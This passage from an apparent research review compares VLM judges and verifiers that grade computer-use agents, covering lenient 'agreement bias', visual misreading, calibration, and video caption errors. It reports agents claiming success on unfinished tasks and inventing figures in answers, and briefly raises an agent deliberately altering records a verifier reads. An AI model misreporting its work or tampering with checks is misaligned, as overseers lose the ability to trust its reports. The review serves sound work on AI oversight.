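| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.5% | 92.7% | 87.7% | 67.3% | 72.1% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9% | 90.2% | 86.2% | 61.6% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
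| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 59.2% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 39.4% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.0% | 99.1% | 54.9% | 31.4% | 97.7% | 2.5% |

Most judges were lenient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed about 20% of the failed runs but rejected under 3% of the successful ones. Across all the judges, wrongly passed runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one. For the strongest judges the ratio was about two to one, partly because the set contained more failed runs than successful ones. Claude Opus 4.8's two error rates were close, at 11% and 9%.

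The researchers attribute two-thirds of all errors to passing an unfinished task and call this the most common error of every judge. The second claim can't be right for GPT-5.2, whose recall figures imply that it wrongly rejected about 119 runs and wrongly passed only about 45.

The 284 hardest runs came mostly from those on which the annotators had disagreed, and 70% were failures. The judges' average accuracy on these runs was 52%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, 69.7%, and recognised about 70% of both successes and failures. A judge that rejected every run would have scored about the same. Because the researchers selected these runs for difficulty, the scores don't predict error rates in ordinary use, but they do show that most judges are poor at detecting failures that read like successes. The newest models in the study date from the first half of 2026, and later ones may do better.

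### Removing parts of the record

To find out what the verdicts depended on, the researchers changed one part of the input at a time.

| Change to the input | Average effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Three screenshots instead of five | under 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| No agent reasoning, actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| No agent reasoning or actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |

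Varying the number of final screenshots from one to 16 changed each judge's accuracy by only two or three points, in no consistent direction. For comparison, rerunning the same judge on the same input, with some randomness in its choice of words, changed 6% to 9% of verdicts. The number of screenshots therefore had no more effect than chance variation, while removing the text had a much larger effect.

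*OSReward* concludes that judges are lenient because they rely more on the agent's narrative than on the screen. Its experiments support only the weaker claim that the text matters a great deal and extra screenshots add little. No test removed every screenshot, and a single final screenshot may contain most of the useful visual evidence. The removed text also included the actions, which record what the agent did. Removing all the text did several times as much damage on websites as on average. There, the actions showed what the agent had typed, which the last few screenshots often didn't.

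Removing only the agent's reasoning comes closer to testing whether judges trust the agent's account too much. If misplaced trust caused most false successes, judges should catch more failures without the reasoning. The reported results give only overall accuracy, which fell slightly without the reasoning, so the reasoning seems to have helped more often than it misled. A more precise experiment would change only the agent's closing statement and keep the screenshots and actions the same.

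The most direct evidence comes from individual cases. In one, the task required the command "git status", which never appeared in the terminal, but the judges gave more weight to the agent's narration than to the missing command. In another, the judges overlooked a spreadsheet result of zero because the formula looked plausible and the save had completed, although the source data on the screen was not zero. The judges' instructions had warned that the action history "may incorrectly claim success or failure", so a general warning doesn't prevent these errors.

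### Agreement bias

Judges can be lenient even without seeing the agent's reasoning. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) gave VLMs the screenshots and actions from about 1,300 runs on websites and Linux desktops, but not the agent's commentary on its work. GPT-5 caught 78% of the failed runs, GPT-4.1 64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 55%, while all three passed at least 86% of the successful ones.

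Andrade and colleagues call this agreement bias. An early version of their paper defined it as a tendency to favour whatever information is in the model's context, and a later version describes it as over-validating what agents do. In one run, an agent that had to buy the cheapest suitable phone case compared no prices and stopped after putting an item in the basket. The judge justified all this as correct. The judges still saw the action that ends a run, which implies that the agent has finished, so the experiment doesn't rule out that they trusted the agent's claims.

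Another experiment gives better evidence that the context affects the verdict. Before seeing the run, the judge used only the instruction and the opening screen to describe how people usually carry out such a task. It then judged the run with that description in its input. On the web tasks, this raised the share of failures that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught from 47% to 71%, but lowered the share of successes it passed from 90% to 84%. When the model wrote the description and the verdict together, with the run already in view, it caught only 49% of failures. Andrade and colleagues found that descriptions written this way tended to fit what the agent had done.

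This also bears on the concern that ZeroGUI may judge too leniently because it describes a successful outcome before it describes the screenshots. Writing expectations first doesn't necessarily make a judge more lenient, and can make it stricter if the model writes them before it sees the run.

Asking the judge eight times and taking the majority answer left the share of failures caught at 48%, because the model leaned towards "success" in most of its answers. Andrade and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may teach models to put pleasing people ahead of accuracy, but they don't test this.

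The quality of the agent also affects how many failures a judge catches. The same Gemini judge caught 63% of failures by two weaker agents but only 47% of those by an agent built on the judge's own model. Many of the failed runs in AgentRewardBench came from weaker agents that got stuck in loops or on error pages, which are easy to spot. A judge's measured false-success rate can therefore understate the true rate once agents improve, even if the judge hasn't changed.

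### Errors of sight and errors of trust

A judge that passes the faulty expense claim may have misread the empty receipt field as containing a file, or it may have read the field correctly but accepted the agent's statement anyway. Sharper images or a better VLM may fix the misreading, but misplaced trust calls for changing what the judge reads or how it weighs the evidence.

The verdict alone doesn't reveal which error occurred. One common test edits the image so that the correct verdict changes and checks whether the judge's verdict changes too. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) sets out a limit on such tests. Let *X* be the original image, *X̃* the edited one and β the value that the judge uses for its verdict. With the text fixed and no random variation between runs,

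Pr(verdict changes) ≤ Pr(β(*X̃*) ≠ β(*X*)).

If an edit adds a receipt and the verdict stays the same, the judge may have missed the receipt, or seen it but given more weight to its expectations. β doesn't change in either case. To tell them apart, an operator could also ask the judge what the receipt field contains, without showing it the agent's account. A correct answer followed by a wrong verdict on the full record would suggest that the judge trusted the agent's account over the receipt.

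In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated visual errors by replacing the images with accurate text. Their benchmark, set in simple simulated grid worlds, pairs each successful run with a failed one. Both runs contain the same actions, but in the failed run a small change to the world stops them from working, as a locked door would. A judge gets a pair right only if it passes the success and rejects the failure, so random guessing would score 25%.

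GPT-5.4 got 46.9% of 98 pairs right from images and 76.5% right when given the true state of the world as text. Replacing the images with text eliminated more than half of its errors. The remaining errors had other causes, such as faulty reasoning about what the actions did. The judge received no reasoning from an agent, so the experiment doesn't measure trust in an agent's account.

Visual errors also occur on real screens. In *OSReward*, judges had more trouble catching misread screens and wrong clicks than planning failures, which are easier to recognise from the text. One agent misread a stock's beta, a measure of volatility, on Yahoo Finance. To catch that mistake, a judge must read the same small figure correctly. Andrade and colleagues describe a run in which the agent and the judge both miscounted the objects in a picture. The two-step method did not help because the judge knew what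 to look for but couldn't count the objects correctly.

A judge may also never receive the decisive screen. *OSReward* tested eight judges on OSWorld, a benchmark of Linux desktop tasks, and showed them only the last five screenshots, which often can't confirm that a long task is complete. On runs longer than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the false-success rate rose from 20% to 37%. Some of these errors may come from OSWorld's scripts, which reject some valid solutions.

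Andrade and colleagues found the opposite pattern on the same benchmark when judges saw every screenshot. Those judges caught 41% of failures in runs of up to ten steps and 89% in runs of more than 30. The extra screenshots may explain part of the difference, but the agent may too, since it succeeded in only 2% of its longest runs and often failed in obvious ways.

### Verdicts that change under harmless changes

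A good judge's verdict should not depend on how the evidence is arranged. Zhang and colleagues showed judges the frames of each run either as one combined picture or as separate images. GPT-4o passed 28% of the successful runs in the combined format and 78% in the separate one, but the prompts were also worded differently, so the layout may not be the cause. Across ten models, the share of pairs judged correctly did not differ by a statistically significant amount between the two formats. They also varied the order, visual style and noise of the frames, and none of the 180 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

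These results are reported more cautiously than those in an earlier abstract on the same benchmark. *GridWM-Judge* described the verdicts of 13 VLMs as brittle to harmless changes in wording, order and rendering. It also reported that models better at predicting the next scene did not necessarily give more stable verdicts, partly because weaker models gave nearly the same verdict every time.

Stable verdicts alone are weak evidence that a judge is accurate. GPT-5.4's verdicts matched perfectly across the two picture formats, but it rejected 94% of the successful runs in both. It had passed 87% of the successful runs in *OSReward*, so even a model's tendency to be strict or lenient depends on the material. Agreement bias is common in judges of computer agents, but an operator can't assume that a judge will show the same bias on a new kind of scene.

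Irrelevant pictures can also change verdicts. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) tested 13 VLM judges with added images that either fitted the material or were misleading. GPT-5.2 changed 10.0% of its verdicts when given a fitting image and 9.1% when given a misleading one, compared with 7.7% when the researchers edited the prompt and left the image alone. For the small model Kimi-VL, the figures were 28.5%, 29.8% and 16.7%. Where the verdicts differed, only about a third went in the direction the image suggested, so the added images mostly introduced noise.

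### Confidence and disagreement

An operator could send doubtful runs to a person, but that requires judges to report low confidence when they are likely to be wrong. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026, *CUAAudit*) tested this with five older VLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models saw only the task and the final screenshot and gave a probability that the run had succeeded. Their accuracy was 82% to 91% on macOS tasks, 66% to 75% on Windows and 68% to 79% on Linux. The judges made many errors even though they saw no account from the agent that could mislead them. Some tasks depend on changes that the final screen doesn't show.

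The study measured confidence with the Brier score. For *N* runs, let *pᵢ* be the judge's probability that run *i* succeeded, and let *yᵢ* be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Then

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)².

A lower Brier score is better. A judge that is 90% sure of success adds 0.81 to the sum if the run failed, while one that is 60% sure adds 0.36. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had much better scores than the three small open models, which tended to be overconfident. Some models with similar accuracy had quite different Brier scores, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a judge's stated confidence is reliable.

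Adjusting a judge's confidence scores afterwards may not help much. Andrade and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to rate its confidence that web runs were correct. 74% of its ratings were in the top tenth of the scale, although only about 47% of such runs had succeeded. Recalibrating the ratings raised the share of failures it caught from 37% to just 40%. Most runs had nearly the same rating, so no threshold could separate successful runs from failed ones.

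Disagreement between judges can be more useful as a warning than agreement is as evidence that a verdict is right. Sumyk and Kosovan found that judges agreed less on Windows and Linux than on macOS, even when the judges were stronger models. They suggest treating disagreement as a sign that the screenshot may not settle the question. The top judges in *OSReward* tended to fail on the same runs, and the kappa between their verdicts was about 0.71. A majority vote of the best three gained only about one percentage point over the best judge alone.

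The same study reports that at least one judge was right on 99% of runs. This figure is of limited use, since a judge that passes everything and one that rejects everything would together reach 100%, and the operator would still have to know which one to believe on each run.

### OS-Shepherd: training a stricter judge

*OSReward* also trained two open judges, called OS-Shepherd. Strong VLMs judged a large collection of runs, and only those with nearly unanimous verdicts were kept, which gave almost 100,000 training examples with written reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B was trained on these, then with reinforcement learning on about 3,100 more runs, most of them false successes that the model recognised only some of the time.

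| | Failed runs passed: before → after | Successful runs rejected: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 40.1% → 14.0% | 1.1% → 13.4% |
| Hardest 284 | 85.9% → 42.4% | 2.3% → 33.7% |

After training, the judge accepted far fewer failed runs but also rejected far more successful ones. On the hardest runs, the average of its two recall scores rose from 55.9% to 61.9%, a modest improvement in telling successes from failures. The researchers report that reinforcement learning changed which errors the model made more than how many. They kept the visual encoder fixed during that stage, so the training did not improve what the encoder extracts from a screenshot.

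A larger version with 35 billion parameters did only slightly better on the hardest runs. The 9-billion-parameter model's main advantage is its price. It costs about $1.36 to judge all 1,019 runs, compared with $86 for Claude Opus 4.8, which matters to developers who need millions of verdicts to train an agent. But its training labels came from judges that tend to miss the same failures, so a failed run that they all missed could enter the training data as a success.

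## Verifiers that check claims against screenshots or the machine itself

Training made OS-Shepherd stricter but didn't change the evidence it used. Other developers have instead changed the procedure, so the judge must find evidence for each requirement before it passes a run. A judge that works through the evidence in several steps is called a verifier. The evidence may come from the recorded screenshots or, if the machine is still available, from the files and databases the agent left behind.

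### WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge

Researchers usually compare newer verifiers with two older judges for web agents. One comes from *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which presented an agent along with a judge to mark its work. The judge, originally GPT-4V, receives the task, the agent's final answer and the screenshots, but not the list of actions, and gives a verdict in one step. On 300 tasks, its verdicts matched human verdicts 75.3% of the time when it received only the last screenshot and 85.3% when it received all of them. With all the screenshots, its kappa with the human verdicts was 0.70, about the same as between the annotators themselves.

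WebVoyager's judge did worse on later agents. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, had people label runs by six web agents on 300 tasks. The judge agreed with those labels 73.9% of the time with GPT-4o and 78.7% with o4-mini. A main cause of disagreement was invented content in the agents' final answers, which often led the judge to pass failed runs.

WebJudge, which Xue and colleagues built in response, is not given the final answer. A model lists the key points of the task, such as the location and minimum rating in a restaurant search. It then describes each screenshot, scores its relevance from 1 to 5, and discards any that score below 3. WebJudge bases its verdict on the key points, the remaining screenshots with the notes on them, and the list of actions. With o4-mini, this raised agreement to 85.7%.

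Hiding the agent's answer keeps it from misleading the judge, but an agent can then find the right page, report the wrong price and still pass. The model that describes the screenshots also knows the task and the key points. Similar knowledge led Pan and colleagues' small captioner to report things that weren't on the screen. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports 20% to 40% disagreement between automatic judges and people on WebVoyager tasks, and recommends human marking until there is a better-tested alternative.

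### How the Universal Verifier works

Microsoft's Universal Verifier (April 2026) keeps the agent's final answer and checks it. Rosset and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that had to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon.

A model first writes the criteria without seeing the run. In this case it wrote three: identify the face wash, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase as far as the agent could without further permission. In early versions, a single call wrote the criteria and scored them, and the model tended to write criteria that the agent had already met. Andrade and colleagues saw the same problem when their judge could see the run while describing how to do the task.

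Criteria can also require too much. In one run, an agent found a concert on Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. An early version of the criteria also required ticket prices and links, which the user had not requested, and the run failed with 5 points out of 9. Without the extra criteria, it passed with 5 out of 6.

The verifier then rates every screenshot's relevance to each criterion. In the face-wash run, one screenshot got 10 for identifying the product and 0 for the purchase, while the last one got 10 for the purchase. The system keeps the few highest-rated screenshots for each criterion, and a model writes down the evidence in each. A decisive screenshot from the middle of a long run can therefore reach the scoring stage without dozens of irrelevant ones. But these notes are scene descriptions too, so an invented or misread detail in them can affect the score.

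The verifier scores the run twice, first using only the text record of what the agent did and claimed, then adding evidence from the screenshots, which overrides the agent's claims. If an agent says it attached a receipt to an expense form, that claim might earn points on the first pass and lose them on the second, when the screenshot shows an empty field. A discrepancy like this marks the claim for closer inspection. Rosset and colleagues don't rely on the second pass alone because a model that can see the page may use it to supply support for a claim the agent had no basis for making.

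One error it caught was a single wrong number. A user had asked about the uses and performance of an image-captioning model. The agent opened the abstract of the model's paper, which reports a 2.8% improvement in the caption score CIDEr, but gave the figure as 6.2% in its answer. WebJudge would not have had the agent's answer to compare with the abstract.

Claims that something is absent are harder to check. If an agent reports that a business has no online booking, the verifier accepts the claim when none of the screenshots shows a way to book, unless the missing thing is commonly known to exist. The verdict therefore depends partly on what the model expects to exist, and such expectations also cause many invented details.

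Criteria written in advance can't list everything an agent might do wrong, so a separate pass looks for unrequested side effects. One user wanted to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor at Amazon and AutoZone, but the agent also added the sensor to the shopping cart. An action like this nearly always results in a failing verdict, even if the comparison is correct.

The verifier reports a score as well as a verdict. The score is

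score = (points earned) / (points available),

and it counts only the criteria that apply. One user asked what a window seat would cost on a direct AirAsia flight, if there was one. The agent earned all 9 points for searching and checking availability but only 1 of 4 for the price, so it scored 10/13, or 77%. With no direct flight, the criterion about the price would have dropped out and the same search would have scored 100%. The verdict answers a different question, whether the user got what they asked for. A login page can stop an agent that did everything right, which gives a high score and a failed verdict. Overseers mostly need the verdict, and the error rates below refer to it.

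All this takes many model calls, 65 for a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria.

### Tests on 140 and 106 runs

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, two sets of web runs by Microsoft's small agent Fara-7B. Their own annotators labelled 140 runs, and annotators hired through the company Browserbase labelled 106 others, with at least two people per run.

| Judge and model | 140 runs: false successes | 140 runs: missed successes | 106 runs: false successes | 106 runs: missed successes |
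|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier had by far the lowest false-success rates, but it rejected almost a third of the successful runs. Those rejections matter more to a developer measuring how often an agent succeeds than to a clerk who can recheck a rejected expense claim.

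Few of the 106 runs had succeeded, so even with the 8%, the published figures imply that nearly two in five of the runs the verifier passed in that set had failed. For WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o, the implied share was nearly four in five.

The result on the 140 runs probably overstates how well the verifier works, because the researchers developed it on those runs over 32 rounds of changes. Both sets are small and come from a single agent. A more capable agent may fail in less obvious ways.

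Rosset and colleagues also used the Universal Verifier to regrade nearly 600 WebVoyager runs by each of two agents. WebVoyager's own judge had passed 74.6% of the runs by Fara-7B and 90.6% of those by an agent based on GPT-5. The verifier passed 37.9% and 71.0%, respectively. WebVoyager's judge is lenient and the verifier misses many successes, so the true rates probably lie in between.

### How much the model matters

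The older judges in the published comparison used older models, so the researchers also tested them with GPT-5.2. On the 140 runs, the new model mostly made both judges stricter. It cut the false successes of WebVoyager's judge from 45% to 10% but raised its missed successes from 24% to 44%, and WebJudge changed in the same way. Kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.43 for WebVoyager's judge and fell from 0.44 to 0.33 for WebJudge, so both stayed below the Universal Verifier's 0.64. The researchers conclude that the verifier's advantage comes from its design.

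Another experiment qualifies this. When GPT-4o both wrote the criteria and scored them, the Universal Verifier passed 36% of the failed runs, compared with 45% for WebVoyager's judge using the same model. The verifier missed 12% of the successes, half the judge's rate, and its kappa was 0.53, so the procedure clearly helped. But a false-success rate near zero also required a stricter model. GPT-5 may be a better choice where missed successes are a bigger concern, since it passed 5% of the failed runs and missed 21% of the successes.

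### Annotators who changed their minds

The annotators first judged each of the 106 runs without seeing the verifier's output, then read its verdict and reasoning and said whether they agreed. They changed 34 (16.6%) of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure.

Some of these changes clearly corrected mistakes. One agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator passed the run because the agent had set the filters correctly, but a cheaper car was visible in the filtered results. People, too, can fill gaps with what usually goes together. The same annotator had accepted an agent's list of services at UPS pickup points because they sounded like normal UPS services, but found none of them when rechecking the screenshots.

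The verifier may also have swayed annotators who had been right. All but one of the 34 changes brought the annotator into agreement with it. The many changes from success to failure don't show that the verifier was right, because most of the initial disagreements were over runs that annotators had passed and the verifier had rejected. Annotators persuaded by unsound reasoning would usually have changed their verdicts in the same direction. No comparison group took a second look without the verifier's reasoning, or read reasoning for a wrong verdict.

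This affects the error rates, because the table uses the labels annotators gave after reading the verifier's reasoning. Against the annotators' first judgements, the verifier's false-success rate was 5%, but it missed 62% of the successes. The rates imply that the number of runs labelled successful fell from about 30 to about 17 after the annotators read its reasoning. The table is also unfair to the other judges on these runs, since the annotators never read those judges' reasoning.

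Both explanations are probably partly true, which would put the missed-success rate between 31% and 62%. A few confirmed examples don't show that all 31 changes were correct. Someone who hasn't read the verifier's verdict could settle many of the disputed cases by checking the screenshots.

### VeriCUA: inspecting the machine after the run

A document can show the right text on the screen and still be unsaved. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) presents a verifier that can check the file itself. After the agent stops, the verifier first identifies the apps, folders and databases on the machine. It then turns the user's instruction into requirements, so that "take one video" becomes "exactly one new video exists". For each requirement, it chooses checks such as taking a fresh screenshot, reading a file or querying an app's database. These checks can read the machine's contents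 but not change them.

The verifier uses fixed rules to turn the findings into a verdict. Each finding must cite a check that the system ran. The verifier can use the agent's statement that it has finished to decide where to look, but not as evidence that a requirement was met. One confirmation from stored data is enough to count a requirement as met, while two separate checks must agree before the verifier rules that the agent failed to meet it. If the evidence is inconclusive, the verifier abstains.

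In one Android run, the user asked for a single video, and the agent recorded three clips and reported success. A VLM that saw only the last screenshot passed the run, as did a checking program that a model had written for the task. VeriCUA read the phone's record of its media files and rejected the run. In another case, both simpler judges rejected a run that had successfully added songs to a playback queue. VeriCUA found the songs in the right order in the app's database.

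| Test set | Last-screenshot judge: accuracy | Its false successes | VeriCUA: accuracy | False successes | Missed successes | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 78.4% | 15.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% | 12.1% | 18% |
| OSWorld (Linux desktop) | 73.4% | 27.9% | 79.5% | 13.9% | 28.7% | 22% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 71.6% | 24.8% | 86.4% | 5.4% | 40.0% | 30% |

These figures count an abstention as a rejection. When VeriCUA reached a decision, it was right 95.1% of the time on AndroidWorld, 88.7% on OSWorld and 91.6% on ScienceBoard. A judge that sees only the last screenshot is a weak baseline. On ScienceBoard, where the agent succeeded in under a quarter of its runs, rejecting every run would have been more accurate than using that judge. The model-written checking programs did somewhat better than the judge, at 76% to 82% accuracy, but they still accepted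 17% to 26% of failed runs.

On AndroidWorld, letting the verifier read files and databases did not reduce false successes. Sun and colleagues also ran a version that could inspect only the screen, and each version passed three of 41 failed runs. The screen-only version decided 45% of runs and recognised 57.6% of the successes, while the full version decided 82% and recognised 87.9%. The strict rules of evidence probably kept false successes low, and the stored data let the verifier confirm successes it would otherwise have left undecided.

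The OSWorld false-success rate may be lower than reported. VeriCUA passed 28 runs that the benchmark's scripts had marked as failures, and the researchers attribute about 18 of these to mistakes in the scripts.

### When only the recording remains

The machine is often no longer available to check, so VeriCUA can also work from a recording by searching the list of actions, enlarging parts of screenshots and going back to earlier ones. In one case, an agent had to find a nearby park, and a map from 18 steps before the end of the run showed a closer park than the one the agent chose. Two of three other judges passed that run.

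A recording may lack the necessary evidence, however. VeriCUA could settle 33% of web runs from screenshots alone. Adding accessibility trees, the structured lists of page contents that browsers produce for screen readers, raised this to 75%, but accuracy stayed at 80.0%. When the evidence doesn't settle a recorded run, the system falls back on an ordinary model verdict based on the last five screenshots and the agent's reasoning and actions.

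That fallback helps explain why the gains on recordings are modest. On all 1,019 runs in *OSReward*, VeriCUA was right 87.2% of the time, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. On the hardest 284 runs, VeriCUA raised accuracy from 57.0% to 70.4%. But most of those runs were failures, which favours a strict judge, and the average of the two recall scores rose only from 65.2% to 68.3%. VeriCUA also used about 350,000 tokens per run, roughly ten times as many as three simpler judges combined.

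VeriCUA may be more useful for confirming failures. When the ordinary verdict on an *OSReward* run was "failure", it was right 83.8% of the time. This rose to 92.7% for the verdicts where VeriCUA's own search also found evidence of failure, but those were only 29% of the total.

### What stored data cannot settle

Reading a value from a file avoids misreading it on the screen, but the checking program can have its own errors. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write checking programs for 33 desktop applications. On 120 runs, the finished programs matched human verdicts 113 times, while a judge that could call up any screenshot matched them 95 times. Screenshot judges can overlook small mistakes, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

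The checking programs needed repairs to reach that level of agreement. A query that searches the wrong place, for example, can report that a file is missing when it isn't. Before repairs, the programs agreed with people 85.2% of the time, not far above the judge's 79%. An automatic process then compared their results with a model's verdicts and fixed the errors it found. In 450 practice runs, it found 76 cases where the checking program was at fault and repaired 68.

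Some results are also visible only in an image. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks that their programs couldn't fully check, for example because success depended on whether an arrow in a diagram joined the right two boxes. Their comparison with the screenshot judge therefore covers only tasks suited to checking by a program.

The final state of a machine doesn't preserve everything the agent did, either. *Veritas* (2026) has models write checking programs and tells them that the program "cannot see the agent's process". If an agent reads through other employees' expense claims before filing the right one, the claims database may look exactly as it would if the agent had gone straight to the form. VeriCUA's accuracy on live machines isn't evidence that it would detect this, because its verdicts were compared with those of benchmark programs that check whether the agent completed the task.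 Ordinary benchmark tasks also don't show what would happen if an agent deliberately altered the records that the verifier reads.

Verifiers are also limited by what they can access. In the Android tests, VeriCUA had full administrator rights and a copy of the apps' stored data from before the run. A firm might arrange this on its own computers, but if its agent books a hotel room, the firm can't query the hotel's database and has to rely on the confirmation page or email.

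A firm that does control the machine can keep both kinds of evidence. The system in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) saves the full recording and leaves the agent's workspace running until an evaluator has finished inspecting it. VeriCUA's results also support combining the two. On a set weighted towards difficult Android runs, three passes that relied mainly on stored data agreed with the official verdict about 81% of the time, and adding a pass that could look at screenshots and image files raised agreement to 87%.

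## Video: invented and omitted events

Footage of a loading bay or a robot arm may be the only evidence of what happened, because there is usually no other record to check. By contrast, a firm that runs an agent on its own computers can often check the result in a file.

Descriptions of video can contain every kind of error found in descriptions of photographs. *SmartSight* (2025), a paper on reducing such errors, lists several more that can occur with video: naming the wrong action, confusing the order of events, leaving out whole segments and making up scenes.

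### Frames that never reach the model

A VLM rarely processes every frame of a video. It usually receives a sample, often at even intervals. If a recording lasts *T* seconds and the model receives *n* evenly spaced frames, the gap between frames is *T*/*n* seconds. An event that lasts *d* seconds, where *d* is shorter than the gap, appears in a frame with probability

P = *nd* / *T*,

provided that it is equally likely to start at any moment. Suppose someone takes a parcel from a loading bay in three seconds during a ten-minute recording. With 16 frames, the chance that any frame shows it is 8%. With 64 frames it is 32%, and only a frame every three seconds, or 200 in all, would make it certain. Even then, one frame of a hand on a parcel looks much the same whether the person is picking it up or putting it down.

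The model must infer what happened between frames. If one frame shows a parcel beside a courier and the next shows neither, "the courier took the parcel" is a reasonable guess, but someone else may have moved it. The description reads the same whether the model saw the act or guessed it. *ELV-Halluc* adds that models can interpret individual frames correctly and still combine them into a wrong account of what happened, especially when a video contains many events.

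### ARGUS: separate scores for invention and omission

*ARGUS* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models by asking them to describe 500 videos in detail. Each video has a human-written description. The videos average 26 seconds and the descriptions average 477 words. Models received 16 frames per video unless they had their own sampling method.

GPT-4o labels each sentence of a model's description as a summary, a visual description or an action, and decides whether the human description supports it. An unsupported sentence costs one point. If the description reports two supported actions in the wrong order, that costs 0.1 points. For a description with *n* sentences, *d* of them supported actions,

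invention cost = (points incurred) / [(*n* − *d*) + 0.1 × *d*(*d* − 1)/2].

The denominator is the researchers' maximum possible cost. The omission cost uses the same method with the texts swapped, so it measures how much of the human description is missing from the model's.

The invention cost can differ from the share of false sentences. For example, suppose a ten-sentence description has two unsupported sentences and four supported actions, two of which are in the wrong order. It incurs 2.1 of a possible 6.6 points. Its invention cost is therefore 32%, although only 20% of its sentences are unsupported. The metric also counts sentences that the human description neither supports nor contradicts, so a true detail that the human writer left out counts as an invention.

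Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest invention cost, at 41%, followed by GPT-4o at about 44%. A small open model had the highest, at 80%. Most models omitted more than they invented, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's omission cost was around 60%. One version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video almost matched GPT-4o on invention, at 45%, but its omission cost was 85%. These models are old, and the omission test is demanding, since few readers need every detail in a 477-word description of a 26-second clip.

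In ARGUS, models that scored worse on invention also tended to score worse on omission (the correlation was 0.65). Photo captions show a trade-off between the two when developers make the same model more cautious. Both findings can hold because ARGUS compares different models, and weaker ones can be worse at both.

Rawal and colleagues also tested five models on 50 of the videos, varying the number of frames from 2 to 64. With more frames, omissions fell steadily in all five models. Inventions fell in the Gemini models and SmolVLM2 but went up and down in MiniCPM-V-2.6 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

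### Human corrections of captions from 2026

*Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 196 clips, most about ten seconds long. Each model wrote a one-paragraph overview and a timeline that divided the clip into about four windows. Annotators watched the clips, corrected the text and labelled the errors. They counted an omission only if the text left out a central event or something else needed to describe the clip adequately.

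| Model | Overviews accepted unchanged | Timelines with a factual error | Timelines with an important omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 72.7% | 24.9% | 16.6% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.1% | 36.4% | 14.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 71.5% | 33.5% | 13.9% |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo | 69.8% | 32.1% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 30.3% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.1% | 46.4% | 19.3% |

The differences among the top four models in the first column are too small to be statistically reliable. The other two columns are lower bounds, because annotators labelled errors only in text they rejected. Only one annotator corrected each caption, and the reviewer who checked the work could see the corrections, so the study can't measure how often two people would independently agree.

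Khedia and colleagues found more factual errors than omissions in every model, the reverse of the usual pattern in ARGUS. Different definitions of an omission probably explain most of this. ARGUS counts every human-written sentence that the model's description doesn't cover as an omission, while Khedia and colleagues ignore missing background detail.

One clip shows a person cleaning a tiled wall with a cloth and a bottle. Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook the person's hands for two people and so invented an interaction in which they squeezed and twisted the fabric together. Its description omitted the cleaning, which was the main event.

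In another clip, the camera moves forward over a white surface where small dark balls roll towards the background. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported that the camera panned right and the balls rolled towards the foreground. Annotators recorded camera errors of this kind in 2.7% of captions when they read the overview, but in 12.8% when they checked the timeline window by window. For 35% of the overviews they accepted, they rejected at least one window of the accompanying timeline.

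Part of this gap arises because the timeline has a field for camera movement, so the model must make a claim there that it can leave out of the overview. But every other kind of error was also 1.5 to 2.8 times as common in the windows as in the overviews. Someone who checks only a model's summary against the footage will learn little about whether its detailed account is right.

The type of footage may also matter. Annotators accepted 72% of overviews of clips from fixed cameras, 58% from body-worn cameras and 56% from cameras on vehicles. The last two groups have only 11 or 12 clips each, and the differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Qwen3.8-27B had a clearer weakness with handheld footage. Annotators rejected 52% of its overviews of those clips, twice the share for fixed cameras, while Qwen3.8-Max did almost equally well on both.

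Automatic scores barely separated accepted overviews from rejected ones. Khedia and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen accepted overview scores better than a randomly chosen rejected one, where guessing gives 0.5. BLEU-4, which measures shared word sequences with approved descriptions, scored 0.51. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which listed defects based on the clips, scored 0.56. This may understate its ability to judge overviews, because it also counted defects in the timeline. It found fewer defects in its own captions than in any other model's, averaging 1.19, compared with 1.64 to 2.48 for the others.

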